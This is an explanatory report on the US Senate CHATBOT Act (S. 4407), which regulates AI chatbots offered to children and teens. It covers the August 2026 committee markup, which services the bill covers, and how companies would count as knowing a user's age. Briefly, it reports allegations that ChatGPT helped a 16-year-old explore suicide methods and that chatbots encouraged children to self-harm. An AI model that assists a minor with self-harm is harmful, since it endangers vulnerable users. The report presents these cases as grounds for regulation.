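# The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407), the US Senate bill on AI chatbots for children and teenagers

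## What the committee approved and where the bill stands

On 5 August 2026, the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation approved the CHATBOT Act, a bill on how companies may offer AI chatbots to children and teenagers. The bill then moved toward the full Senate, which is not known to have voted on it. It dies if the House and Senate do not both pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

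A chatbot is a program that simulates conversation by answering what its user types or says. Some, such as ChatGPT, can handle almost any task. Others, such as Character.AI and Replika, act as a friend, mentor or romantic partner, and people usually call these companion chatbots. The name of the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) stands for Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology. A separate House bill, H.R. 7985, has the same short name. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a background paper by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the House bill as a measure against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

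Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, introduced S. 4407 on 28 April 2026. His cosponsors were Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California and Republican John Curtis of Utah. Below, "introduced text" means the version filed that day (U.S. Senate, *S. 4407*, 2026), and "committee text" means the version the committee approved in August. In the introduced text, a child is anyone under 13, a teen is anyone from 13 to 17, and "minor" covers both.

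According to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*, the bill as introduced would let a child use a chatbot only through a family account, which a parent controls. For a teen the family account would be optional, but the company would need a parent's permission before the teen could use the chatbot. Safety settings would start at their most protective level in a family account and stay fixed at that level for a teen without one. The introduced text would also ban targeted advertising to minors. A one-page summary from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) adds that the National Science Foundation would study how chatbots affect children's mental health, relationships and social development, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on whether companies comply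 and whether the family account settings work. The committee text keeps the family accounts and the consent rule, according to Cruz, and adds duties concerning suicide and obscene material.

### Minors, chatbots and existing law

About two-thirds of American teenagers had used a chatbot as of 2025, and about a quarter used one daily, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a companion bill that the committee took up the same day. A Congressional Research Service paper cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media group, in which 12% of teens had used companion chatbots for emotional or mental health support. That figure may include teens who used a general-purpose chatbot in that way. The paper also cites a 2026 Pew Research Center report, which found that about half of adults use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support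 or advice.

Neither congressional document gives a sample size for the teen figures, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. Neither figure covers children under 13, for whom the bill's rules are strictest. The figures also count users and don't measure harm. The Congressional Research Service warns that much of what is known about harm comes from short studies or from the companies themselves. Senators were moved more by personal accounts. ArcaMax reported in April that the sponsors unveiled the bill shortly after parents had testified in Congress about children who died by suicide after online interactions, including with chatbots.

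A federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), already requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It has no comparable requirement for teenagers, and it does not regulate what a chatbot may say.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces COPPA and would be the main enforcer of the CHATBOT Act. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and asked seven companies how they assess and limit the effects on minors. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, can sue companies on behalf of residents, and COPPA already lets them do so in federal court.

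### The markup and the missing tally

A markup is the meeting at which a committee debates a bill, votes on amendments and decides whether to send it to the full chamber. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 24* (2026), the agenda for 5 August, listed five bills on children and technology, along with Coast Guard promotions. Much of the bargaining happens before such a meeting. In the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement at Markup of Kids Online Safety Bills*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, its senior Democrat, said she was sure staff had worked nearly all night to prepare the texts.

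Sponsors often rewrite a bill before markup and offer the new version as a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text. The substitute for the Youth AI Privacy Act follows the usual form, striking everything after the enacting clause (the formula that opens every bill) and then setting out a complete new act. The committee can amend the substitute, and its last step is to order the bill reported.

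The committee ordered the bill "to be reported", which means that it authorized its chair to send the bill to the full Senate, in this case with a favorable recommendation. The chair must then file the bill as a separate step, often with a written report that explains it section by section. After that, the Senate places the bill on its Legislative Calendar, the list of bills that are ready for the floor.

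In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, a release from the same day, the committee wrote that the bill had advanced "with unanimous support". Its own record of the session, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, puts the bill under the heading "Agreed to by voice vote". The two are compatible. In a voice vote the chair asks first for the ayes and then for the noes, and judges the result by ear. The clerk takes down no names, so there is no tally to consult. Senators who want their positions on paper ask for a roll call, and the committee held two that morning: 28 to 0 for the Coast Guard promotions, and 15 to 13 along party lines for the SCREEN Act, a bill on age checks for pornography sites. (The second result did not count, because too few senators were in the room. The committee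 has to vote again.)

Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*, uses the more careful wording that the CHATBOT Act cleared the committee "without recorded objection". The evidence doesn't show more than that, including whether all 28 senators were in favor. A member with doubts about one provision could let the bill through on a voice vote and argue against that provision on the floor.

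### What the committee changed

The committee adopted a substitute by Cruz, Schatz and Curtis, and two amendments by Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The record marks all three "as modified", meaning their sponsors changed the wording before the vote.

It is unclear what the Kim amendments do. The record lists them only as "Kim 1" and "Kim 2", and no public description of either has turned up. Six days before the markup, Kim and the Ohio Republican Jon Husted introduced the CHAT Act 2.0, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026). That bill would stop companion chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves, posing as humans or licensed professionals, or drawing minors into romantic exchanges. The amendments may have included parts of it, but nothing published connects the two.

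The substitute is easier to describe, though only at second hand. A search turned up no public copy of the committee text, so the accounts of senators and outside groups have to stand in for its wording. The fullest comes from the Office of Senator John Curtis, which lists four provisions that the substitute took from the SAFE KIDS Act, an earlier bill by Curtis and Schiff:

- Chatbots must regularly and clearly remind users that they are talking to AI and not to a person.
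- Companies may not materially assist a minor in planning or attempting suicide.
- Companies may not provide obscene material to minors.
- If a minor asks about committing suicide, the company must direct the minor to outside crisis help and notify a parent or guardian as soon as feasible.

In his remarks at the markup, Cruz described some of these duties more mildly. He said companies would have to make "reasonable efforts" to stop chatbots from presenting obscene material or facilitating suicidal ideation, and would notify parents only where the minor's account is linked to a family account. A company whose chatbot sometimes behaves unpredictably could make reasonable efforts and still violate a flat ban. Cruz's version is probably closer to the bill's text, since the committee's release also mentions reasonable efforts, while the Curtis list reads like a summary for constituents.

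According to Cantwell's statement, the version before the committee would let parents limit the time a child spends with a chatbot and turn off push alerts and rewards. She also welcomed a provision that leaves states free to enact stronger protections.

### Who supports it, and why

Cruz argues for the bill mainly as a way to give parents control. When he introduced it, he said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* that the rapid development of chatbots had left many parents "in the dark" and that Congress could put them back in charge. He thinks chatbots can help children learn, and he presents the safeguards as a way to keep that benefit and help the United States lead in deploying AI. Schatz focuses more on the chatbots themselves. He pointed to reports of chatbots encouraging children to hurt themselves and replacing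 friends and family for some children, and he wants to hold the companies accountable. In August he spoke of mandatory safeguards for all minors and of parents managing AI use by "young kids". The two arguments can conflict, because a parent with full control can also switch off a safeguard.

The coalition behind the bill is an odd one. The committee's August release names 18 groups:

- a teachers' union and a professional body, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Counseling Association;
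- the technology policy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI and the Digital Progress Institute;
- several conservative organizations, namely the America First Policy Institute, American Principles Project, Bull Moose Project, Citizens for Renewing America and the Concerned Women for America Legislative Action Committee;
- campaigners against trafficking, pornography or bullying, among them 3Strands Global Foundation, Street Grace, the Interparliamentary Taskforce on Human Trafficking, NCOSE, Enough is Enough and David's Legacy Foundation;
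- the HSA Coalition and Pearl at the Mailbox.

The committee's April list had 23 names. The five that are missing in August are the Abundance Institute, the Hispanic Business Council, Not On Our Watch Texas, the June Coalition and the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention. The rewritten bill probably isn't why they are missing, since they were already absent from the list Schatz's office published in April.

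Other groups support the bill but appear on neither list. Issue One, a political reform group, includes it among the bills it endorses in *Senate Markup Shows Need for Congress to Pass Meaningful Kids Online Safety*. AASA, the school superintendents' association, describes itself as "generally supportive" in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2026), but is withholding a formal endorsement until a floor vote. Casper reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, wrote to the committee before the markup to oppose the bill.

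### Since August

After the markup, Cruz said he would seek passage on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House, which had passed its own children's package in June (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). AASA thought floor time might come as early as September.

There is little sign that the bill has advanced since the committee approved it. In late August the bill-tracking site Modern Action still showed the committee's order as the latest official action. On 28 August the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that supports the bill, published a wish list for the rest of the year. It described the bill as awaiting a vote of the full Senate and could not identify a House member leading it there (CCDH, 2026). No later news has surfaced of a floor vote or of anyone attaching the bill to a larger one. There is also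 no news of a written committee report or a place on the calendar, but those steps get so little press that one could have happened in late autumn without much notice.

The time between a committee ordering a bill reported and the bill reaching the Senate calendar varies widely, even under the same chair. According to the tracking site Legilist, the Commerce Committee ordered one bill reported on 12 February 2026, Cruz filed it with a written report on 22 April, and the Senate passed it on 11 May, 88 days after the order. At that pace, the CHATBOT Act would pass the Senate around the start of November. For another of the committee's bills, Legilist shows an order on 30 July 2025 and no written report until 13 April 2026. A wait of that length would put the CHATBOT Act on the calendar in April 2027, more than three months after it had expired.

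Reaching the calendar does not guarantee a vote either. The quickest way to pass a bill in the Senate is by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. On 30 September, Cruz alone blocked a bill by the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Any senator can do the same to his CHATBOT Act. The slower way is to schedule debate and find 60 votes to end it, which takes floor time that party leaders ration tightly at the end of a year. Supporters could instead ask the leaders to add the text to a large bill that has to pass, such as one that funds the government.

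If the Senate passes the CHATBOT Act, the bill could still fail in the House. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media and other platforms that the committee also approved on 5 August, passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in 2024 but died in the House. Both chambers must pass the CHATBOT Act in identical form before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or it will lapse. The sponsors could introduce it again in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and start over in committee, and the August vote would carry no legal weight.

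## Which chatbots and companies the bill covers

The CHATBOT Act would put the same duties on every service it covers, whether people use it to debug code or as a romantic companion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that every covered chatbot would need the same federally prescribed family account system. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* likewise criticizes "rigid, government-mandated design standards". How much these objections matter depends on how many services fall under the bill's definitions of an AI chatbot, a covered entity and a user.

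### What counts as an AI chatbot

Section 2 of the U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), as introduced, defines an AI chatbot as artificial intelligence that accepts a user's input, holds interactive conversations and produces output, all in an "open-ended natural-language or multimodal manner". "Open-ended" presumably means that people can use their own words, which would exclude a help menu with five buttons. "Multimodal" includes chatbots that people speak to or send pictures to.

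Some systems that can do all this are still not AI chatbots under the bill. The definition excludes a system if its output is:

- "pre-determined or scripted";
- limited to "contextualized replies" or to "a narrow, specified purpose", such as customer service, the operations of a business, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- limited to an educational product or service, meaning one that mainly informs, trains or instructs people so that they gain some knowledge, skill or craft.

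Parts of the list are unclear. The introduced text does not explain "contextualized replies", but the phrase probably covers the replies that email programs suggest. "Productivity and analysis related to source information" seems to describe tools that summarize or search documents the user supplies.

The most important word in the exclusions is "limited", because it makes them depend on what a system will produce, whatever its owner built it for. A bank's bot that discusses only accounts and cards is outside the bill. If the bank switches the same chat window to a general language model that will also advise a 14-year-old about a breakup, the output is no longer limited to customer service. A tutoring program that covers only fractions is not an AI chatbot under the bill, but ChatGPT is, even when a child asks it about fractions, because it will also discuss nearly anything else.

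The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group (CCIA, 2026), warned the committee on 3 August that the definition could cover customer-service bots, productivity tools and educational services. This looks overstated for the introduced text, which excludes all three as long as the bot stays on its subject. But many bots built on general models stray from it, and CCIA was commenting on a revised version, in which the exclusions may be weaker.

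### The words "as its primary function"

The bill's duties apply to a service that offers an AI chatbot only if the service is a covered entity. The introduced text defines a covered entity as a "public-facing website, online service, or software application" that provides an AI chatbot to users "as its primary function". "Public-facing" excludes tools that only a company's own staff can use. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026) treats the bill as relevant to companies that sell to schools, but a chatbot that only one school's pupils can use may not be public-facing either.

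The definition applies to individual websites and apps rather than companies, so the bill can cover some of a company's products and not others. The introduced text covers Google's Gemini app, which exists to provide a chatbot. It does not cover Gmail, which has Gemini built in but is mainly an email service. Likewise, it covers the Meta AI app but not the assistant inside Instagram.

The bill as introduced gives no test for deciding which function is primary. Lawyers could argue from how people spend their time in an app, where its revenue comes from or how the company advertises it. They could also dispute whether to assess the whole app or just the assistant inside it. An assistant with its own name and tab inside Instagram is arguably an "online service" in its own right, and its primary function is to chat.

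Removing the words "as its primary function" would end most of these arguments. Any public-facing website or app that provides an AI chatbot would then be a covered entity, even if the chatbot were a minor feature. This would include social networks, games, browsers and online shops, unless their chatbots fell under an exclusion.

CCIA complained in a letter to the committee that "recent revisions" had already removed the limitation and so greatly expanded the range of covered services. CCIA criticizes three bills in the letter and doesn't say which one had been revised. It almost certainly means the CHATBOT Act, because it asks in the same paragraph for changes to the definition of "covered entity", a term that the other AI bill in the letter doesn't use. The letter is the only evidence of the change. The Senate Commerce Committee's record of the markup includes no definitions, and nobody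 outside the committee can check without the committee text. Senators adopted the substitute "as modified" two days after CCIA wrote, so they could also have restored the limitation.

No public explanation for the change has turned up. The sponsors may have wanted to avoid an exemption that had already caused a dispute in the states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could benefit Google and Meta. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. By September, McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, was describing a wider effort by technology companies to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.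 The phrase "as its primary function" would have given these companies much the same exemption in federal law.

### Eight hard cases

The table applies both versions to eight kinds of service. The right-hand column assumes that the committee deleted the four words and left the other definitions unchanged, which may be wrong. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and a court could disagree with several of them.

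| Service | Introduced text | Without "as its primary function" |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant, such as ChatGPT | Covered | Covered |
| Companion app, such as Replika | Covered | Covered |
| Assistant inside a social network | Probably not covered, because the network mainly does something else | Probably covered, though many members may not count as "users" |
| Homework tutor | Not covered if it sticks to teaching; probably covered if it will chat about anything | The same, but an open-ended tutor inside a larger learning app is now covered too |
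| Customer-service bot | Not covered, even if it strays, because the shop or bank mainly does something else | Not covered if it sticks to customer service; probably covered if it strays |
| Character in a video game | Not covered, because the app is mainly a game | Not covered if scripted; probably covered if it will talk about anything |
| Search engine that answers in prose | Probably not covered, unless conversation is its main function | Probably covered if people can hold a conversation with it; doubtful for a single summary above the links |
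| Developer whose model runs inside another firm's app | The app is covered if it is mainly a chatbot; the developer probably is not | More such apps are covered; the developer probably still is not |

A game character that improvises its lines but discusses only the game's fictional world is hard to classify. The game's publisher could claim that the character has "a narrow, specified purpose". However, all five examples in the definition are work tasks, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples that follow it. The maker of a companion app could likewise claim that companionship is a narrow purpose, but that argument should fail because such an app is designed to let users talk about anything.

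It is unclear which search engine features count as conversation. A summary above the links answers a single query, while a mode that remembers the query and takes follow-up questions is much closer to ChatGPT. EFF thought the definition in the GUARD Act, another Senate bill on minors and chatbots, was broad enough to cover Google's search summaries and the research tool Perplexity. The CHATBOT Act is less likely to cover the summaries because its definition requires interactive conversation. Perplexity might be a covered entity even under the introduced text, if a court decided that its primary function was conversation rather than search.

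Many apps don't run their own AI. They send each message to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose model writes the reply, and then show the reply under their own brand. The CHATBOT Act's duties seem to fall on the app's operator, because the app is the public-facing service. CCIA wants the bill to exclude the model's developer expressly, which suggests that its members see some risk in leaving the point to interpretation. The U.S. Senate's Youth AI Privacy Act substitute gives some duties to both the "deployer", who makes a chatbot available, and the "developer", who builds or substantially modifies the algorithm. For example, a developer that knows a user is a minor may not configure the chatbot to advertise to that user. That bill also has no primary-function test, and its definition of a chatbot lacks the CHATBOT Act's exclusions for narrow purposes and education.

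### Teens who chat without logging in

The introduced text defines a user as an individual who "registers an account or creates a profile in order to access" the chatbot. Someone who opens a website and starts typing without doing either is not a user under the bill.

For children under 13 this makes less difference than one might expect. The family account rule applies to any "individual" whom the company knows to be a child, so a company could not knowingly let a nine-year-old chat without an account. (How a company comes to know this is a separate problem, and a harder one when the child has told it nothing.)

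For teens, by contrast, the company must notify a parent and get consent only before the teen creates an account or profile. The protective default settings also apply only to accounts, and the ban on targeted advertising protects only a "user". A 15-year-old whose mother refuses consent could therefore use the chatbot without logging in, wherever the service allows it, and the company would break none of these rules even if it knew the teen's age.

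The bill may not cover a service that has no accounts. To be covered, an entity must provide its chatbot "to users", and under the bill's definitions a service where nobody registers has no users. Read literally, the bill would place no obligations on an anonymous companion site, even toward small children. A judge might reject that reading, but courts usually follow the definitions Congress writes.

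The phrase "in order to access" in the definition of a user may exclude people who use assistants inside larger services. Suppose a girl joined a social network at 13 to see her friends' photos, and the network later added a chatbot. She did not register in order to access the chatbot and can use it without creating a new account, so she may not be a "user" and the network may never have to ask her parents. Deleting "as its primary function" would then have less effect than CCIA fears, unless the committee also changed the definition of a user. It is not known whether it did. The definition also matters for the new duties on suicide. If the committee wrote them for users, they would not cover a teen in crisis who hadn't logged in.

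A similar dispute has come up in Arizona, where a state bill limited its rules for minors to "an account holder who is a minor". Jai Jaisimha, cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that provisions of this kind are a "technical loophole". But the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, warns that duties toward minors who haven't identified themselves could push companies to check everyone's age or collect more data about users' behavior. Congress would face the same tradeoff, because protecting teens who don't log in would require companies to work out the ages of users without accounts or make everyone register.

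### Companion chatbots or all general assistants

CCIA wants the law to cover only AI systems "designed and marketed to foster sustained social or emotional relationships with users", which would settle most of the hard cases by covering far fewer services. ChatGPT would probably be excluded, along with nearly everything else in the table except the companion app. CCIA argues that tools for getting tasks done have little to do with the harms that worry Congress, yet the companies offering them would bear the full cost of compliance.

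Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, is also wary of broad rules. The paper, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, recommends safeguards that target documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools. The bill as introduced would cut some children off. A 16-year-old who wants help with a chemistry problem would need a parent's permission to open a ChatGPT account, and some parents won't answer the request.

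Teenagers don't limit their use of a chatbot to the purpose its company intended, which is a problem for CCIA's definition. The National Law Review describes a California lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, who was 16. According to the complaint, he first used ChatGPT for homework, but it came to act as a kind of therapist and helped him explore methods of suicide. These are allegations, and one case can't show how often such things happen. But in September 2025 both OpenAI and Meta said they were changing how their chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI And Meta Say They’re Fixing AI Chatbots to Better Respond* (2025). ChatGPT is a general assistant, so under CCIA's definition it would have had no duties under the bill.

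According to the findings in the Senate's Youth AI Privacy Act substitute, a third of teens have chosen an AI "companion" over a human for a serious conversation. The findings don't specify whether ChatGPT counts as a companion, so the figure isn't enough to settle the argument.

The sponsors evidently meant to include general assistants. The Senate Commerce Committee credits chatbots with supporting learning, research and creativity, which describes ChatGPT better than Replika. The committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) justifies limits on time and memory by the risk that a chatbot will drift into unsafe behavior over a long conversation. Any chatbot that can hold a long conversation poses that risk, including a general assistant. Companies are also offering general assistants to younger children. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, criticized Google for opening Gemini to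 under-13s through Family Link, its system of parent-managed accounts.

It is also hard to define companion chatbots without covering general assistants. The CHAT Act, an earlier bill, applied to AI systems whose main purpose is to simulate interpersonal interaction. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* concluded that it would cover Replika and Character.AI but might also cover ChatGPT, Gemini, the language app Duolingo and chatbots in video games. WaTech (2025), Washington State's technology agency, describes companion chatbots as systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship. The traits it lists include retaining a user's history and keeping up a personal dialogue, both of which a general assistant with memory can also do.

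CCIA's phrase "designed and marketed" would avoid that result, but it would make a company's advertising part of the test. A company could then avoid coverage by relabeling its companion app as a productivity coach and changing little else.

CCIA has a stronger case on minor features of larger services. Teenagers are unlikely to confide in a store's assistant that helps people choose running shoes, so a parental dashboard for it would be of little use. The bill's exclusion for narrow purposes already exempts that assistant as long as it only discusses shoes. If it will also talk with a teenager about loneliness, it's hard to see why the teenager should have less protection because the same website sells shoes.

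## When a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor

Most duties in the CHATBOT Act begin only once a company knows that a user is a child or a teen. In the introduced text, these include the requirements for family accounts for children and parental consent for teens, and the ban on targeted advertising. They also include a one-time duty, when the law takes effect, to close minors' existing accounts that lack a family account or a parent's consent. The number of young people the bill would protect therefore depends on what counts as knowing.

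The bill as introduced defines knowing as having "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A company has actual knowledge if, for example, a 12-year-old enters her real birth date in the sign-up form. It has implied knowledge if nobody has told it outright that a user is a minor, but its information clearly points to one. The phrase comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which uses it to help determine whether a company that breaks an FTC rule owes a fine.

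### Between COPPA and a duty to check everyone

According to the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology*, COPPA applies when a service is directed to children under 13 or when its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. A general-audience service is therefore covered only if its operator has actual knowledge. The Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn’t need to abandon the “actual knowledge” standard* describes this test as holding a platform responsible only when someone directly informs it that a particular user is under 13.

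The FTC has repeatedly declined to broaden the actual-knowledge test. In 2011 it said Congress had deliberately rejected a test based on circumstantial evidence, such as browsing patterns or friend networks, because platforms would have guessed ages or blocked people too widely. Some lawmakers and advocacy groups later asked for a "constructive knowledge" test, which would hold a company to what it should have inferred. The FTC refused in December 2023 because it thought the change was outside its statutory authority, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's summary, *FTC Approves NPR Updating the COPPA Rule*. The FTC's *Children’s Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) still has the actual-knowledge test, which Congress would have to change. The CHATBOT Act would add a broader test for chatbots alongside it.

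COPPA's test gives companies an incentive not to find out how old their users are. Privacy specialists call this the "actual knowledge" paradox, a phrase used in *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Counting implied knowledge weakens this incentive, because a company can't escape its duties just by leaving the age box off its sign-up form.

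The CHATBOT Act is narrower than COPPA in one respect, because it has no separate rule for services directed to children. COPPA covers an app made for eight-year-olds to chat with cartoon animals, regardless of what its operator knows about each user. The CHATBOT Act's family account rule would apply only if the company knew that the individual user was a child, though the maker of such an app would have trouble denying that it knew.

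Other bills would require companies to check users' ages. The GUARD Act, which the Judiciary Committee reported to the U.S. Senate (2026) in May, would require this for chatbots. The SCREEN Act would require it for sexually explicit material, and would not accept a user's own statement that they are an adult. A company that failed to check would violate such a law even if all its users were adults, but it would violate the CHATBOT Act only if it knew a user was a minor and failed to act. Ambrose's criticism that chatbot bills copy age verification from social media laws therefore fits the GUARD Act much better than the CHATBOT Act.

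### How enforcers would judge

Section 7 of the introduced text requires the FTC and state attorneys general to rely on "competent and reliable evidence" and consider the "totality of circumstances" when deciding whether a company knew that a user was a minor. This includes whether "a reasonable and prudent person" in the same position would have realized that the user was a child or teen. No single fact is decisive. For example, the evidence could include both a birth date that makes the user 25 and many conversations about middle school.

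Under the same section, nothing in the bill requires a company to set up age verification or age gating (asking users their age and turning away anyone too young), or to "affirmatively collect" data on age that it doesn't already collect in the normal course of business. The FTC could therefore argue that a company would have known a user was 14 if it had paid attention to the information it already had, but not that it would have known if it had asked for ID.

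It is unclear how much attention a company must pay to signs that a user is a minor. Chatbot companies store enormous numbers of conversations in which people mention their schools and birthdays, and no employee reads most of them. The introduced text leaves open whether a company knows what a user wrote if only the model has processed it. This makes the standard harder to apply to chatbots than to shopping sites, which collect much less information about their customers' lives.

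Like the CHATBOT Act, the Kids Off Social Media Act, introduced in Congress in 2024, had a section on deciding when knowledge of a user's age is "fairly implied". The Kids Online Safety Act would go further and direct the FTC to issue guidance on "indicia or inferences of age", according to the Reason Foundation, although the guidance would not be binding. Section 7 of the CHATBOT Act doesn't call for guidance, so companies would learn what counts as knowledge mainly from enforcement cases.

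The committee text probably keeps the standard. In its letter of 3 August, CCIA objected to the CHATBOT Act's "fairly implied" wording and asked the committee to delete it. CCIA also acknowledged a "stated intent not to require age assurance", which suggests that the disclaimers were still in the bill. The committee could have changed either in the next two days, but Cruz mentioned no such change in his markup remarks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute as modified again* (2026), the substitute for the Youth AI Privacy Act, has an identical definition of knowledge.

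### The standard applied to four cases

Suppose a user of unknown age mentions once that some ninth-grade homework is due tomorrow. Ninth graders are usually 14 or 15, but parents and tutors also bring their homework to chatbots, so one remark probably isn't enough to show that the company knows the user is a minor. The evidence is stronger if the user calls it "my homework" and complains about a curfew the next day. It is stronger still if the chatbot saves "user is in ninth grade" to its memory and adjusts its answers to that grade, because the product is then using a fact the company claims not to know.

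Even if the company learns that a user is a teen, the consent rule may no longer apply. The company must get consent only before a teen creates an account, and it must close only accounts that exist when the law takes effect. Neither provision plainly covers a teen who signs up a year later and reveals her age in the tenth conversation. The advertising ban would cover her, and the fixed protective settings arguably would too. If she turned out to be 12, the company would have to require a family account. The gap for teens looks like a drafting mistake, and the committee may have fixed it.

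A user who states an age of 15 has given the company actual knowledge, unless the statement was a joke or part of a role-play. A later claim to be 19 doesn't automatically undo that. Both statements can be true if they were made four years apart, but a reasonable and prudent person would not believe a user who claims to be 19 a minute after the app asks for a parent's email address. The disclaimers in section 7 don't help the company here, because it already has both statements and needs no new data to notice the conflict.

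Many companies use software that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. On a hypothetical service with 200 minors and 800 adults, the software correctly flags 180 of the minors but also flags 120 of the adults. It catches 90% of the minors, but only 60% of the flagged accounts belong to minors. If the company treats every flag as knowledge, 120 adults will have to prove their age or involve a parent, but if it ignores the flags, 180 minors will go without the bill's protections.

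The introduced text doesn't say how sure a company must be that a user is a minor. People don't usually claim to know something that has a 40% chance of being false, so a flag that puts the chance at 60% probably isn't enough alone. The usual civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", doesn't change this, because it applies to whether the FTC has proved that the company knew, and a 60% suspicion is still only a suspicion. Enforcers can still consider the flag along with other circumstances, and it might be enough when combined with a remark about ninth grade. A company would also have trouble dismissing the score as meaningless if it used the same score to decide which accounts may see adult content.

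A South Dakota bill on conversational AI sets a stricter test for one of its duties, which applies when an operator "knows or has a reasonable certainty" that an account holder is under 13. A flag that put the chance of this at 60% would clearly not meet the test, and even one at 90% would be arguable.

**A service popular with teens.** CCIA fears that enforcers will use "aggregate information about a service's user base" as proof of knowledge. For example, if a company's survey showed that 40% of its users were in high school, the FTC might argue that the company knew each of those users was a minor. The wording of section 7 weighs against this argument, because it requires that a reasonable person would have known that "the individual" was a minor, and the survey doesn't show which users are in high school. The survey could still add weight to other evidence about a particular user, and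 if nearly all of a service's users were teens, the company could hardly assume that a new user was an adult.

Congress can specify that audience data counts as evidence of users' ages. An earlier children's privacy bill listed kinds of this evidence, including an operator's analytics and complaints from parents. The CHATBOT Act as introduced has no such list. If the sponsors meant to require facts about the specific user, as CCIA reads their intent, they could settle the point by adding a sentence that says so.

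### How companies estimate age, and what has leaked

Most chatbot companies already set a minimum age. According to EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT are closed to children under 13, and Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. EFF also lists Google's Gemini as closed to children under 13, but Google has opened it to some of them through Family Link. By itself, a minimum age keeps out only people who admit to being too young.

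Companies have therefore started to estimate age. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was introducing age prediction in ChatGPT, based on signals such as how long an account has existed, the times of day when it is active and the age the user gave. Adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with a selfie. Meta uses AI to find suspected teens on its social networks and move them into teen accounts, even if they claim to be adults. YouTube predicts whether a user is over or under 18 regardless of the birth date on the account, and users can correct a wrong prediction with a government ID, a credit card or a selfie. The Reason Foundation cites Meta and YouTube as evidence that companies are moving beyond self-reported ages without a federal law like the CHATBOT Act.

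Estimating age from a selfie also produces errors. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, tested six programs that estimate age from a photo of a face. On one set of visa photos, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. That is accurate enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but an error of that size can easily make a 16-year-old look 19, and the bill's duties for teens end on the 18th birthday. A regulator would most want to know the share of 16- and 17-year-olds whom a system passes as adults, which the average error doesn't measure.

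The FTC has encouraged companies to use age verification tools. In February 2026 it said it would not bring certain COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal information without first getting a parent's consent, if they collect it solely to determine a user's age. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) explains that the company must not use the data for anything else, such as marketing, and may keep only what it needs for the check. The method must also give reasonably accurate results. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency viewed age verification as a tool, not a new obligation under COPPA, according to Mondaq's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA*.

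Collecting ID creates a risk that it will be stolen. EFF cites two incidents. In 2025, hackers broke into a customer service contractor for the chat platform Discord and may have obtained government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had the photos because people had appealed decisions about their age. In 2024, it emerged that AU10TIX, which checks identities for large platforms, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year. These cases don't show how often breaches happen, but the Discord case shows how an age check can leave documents with a company that most users have never heard of.

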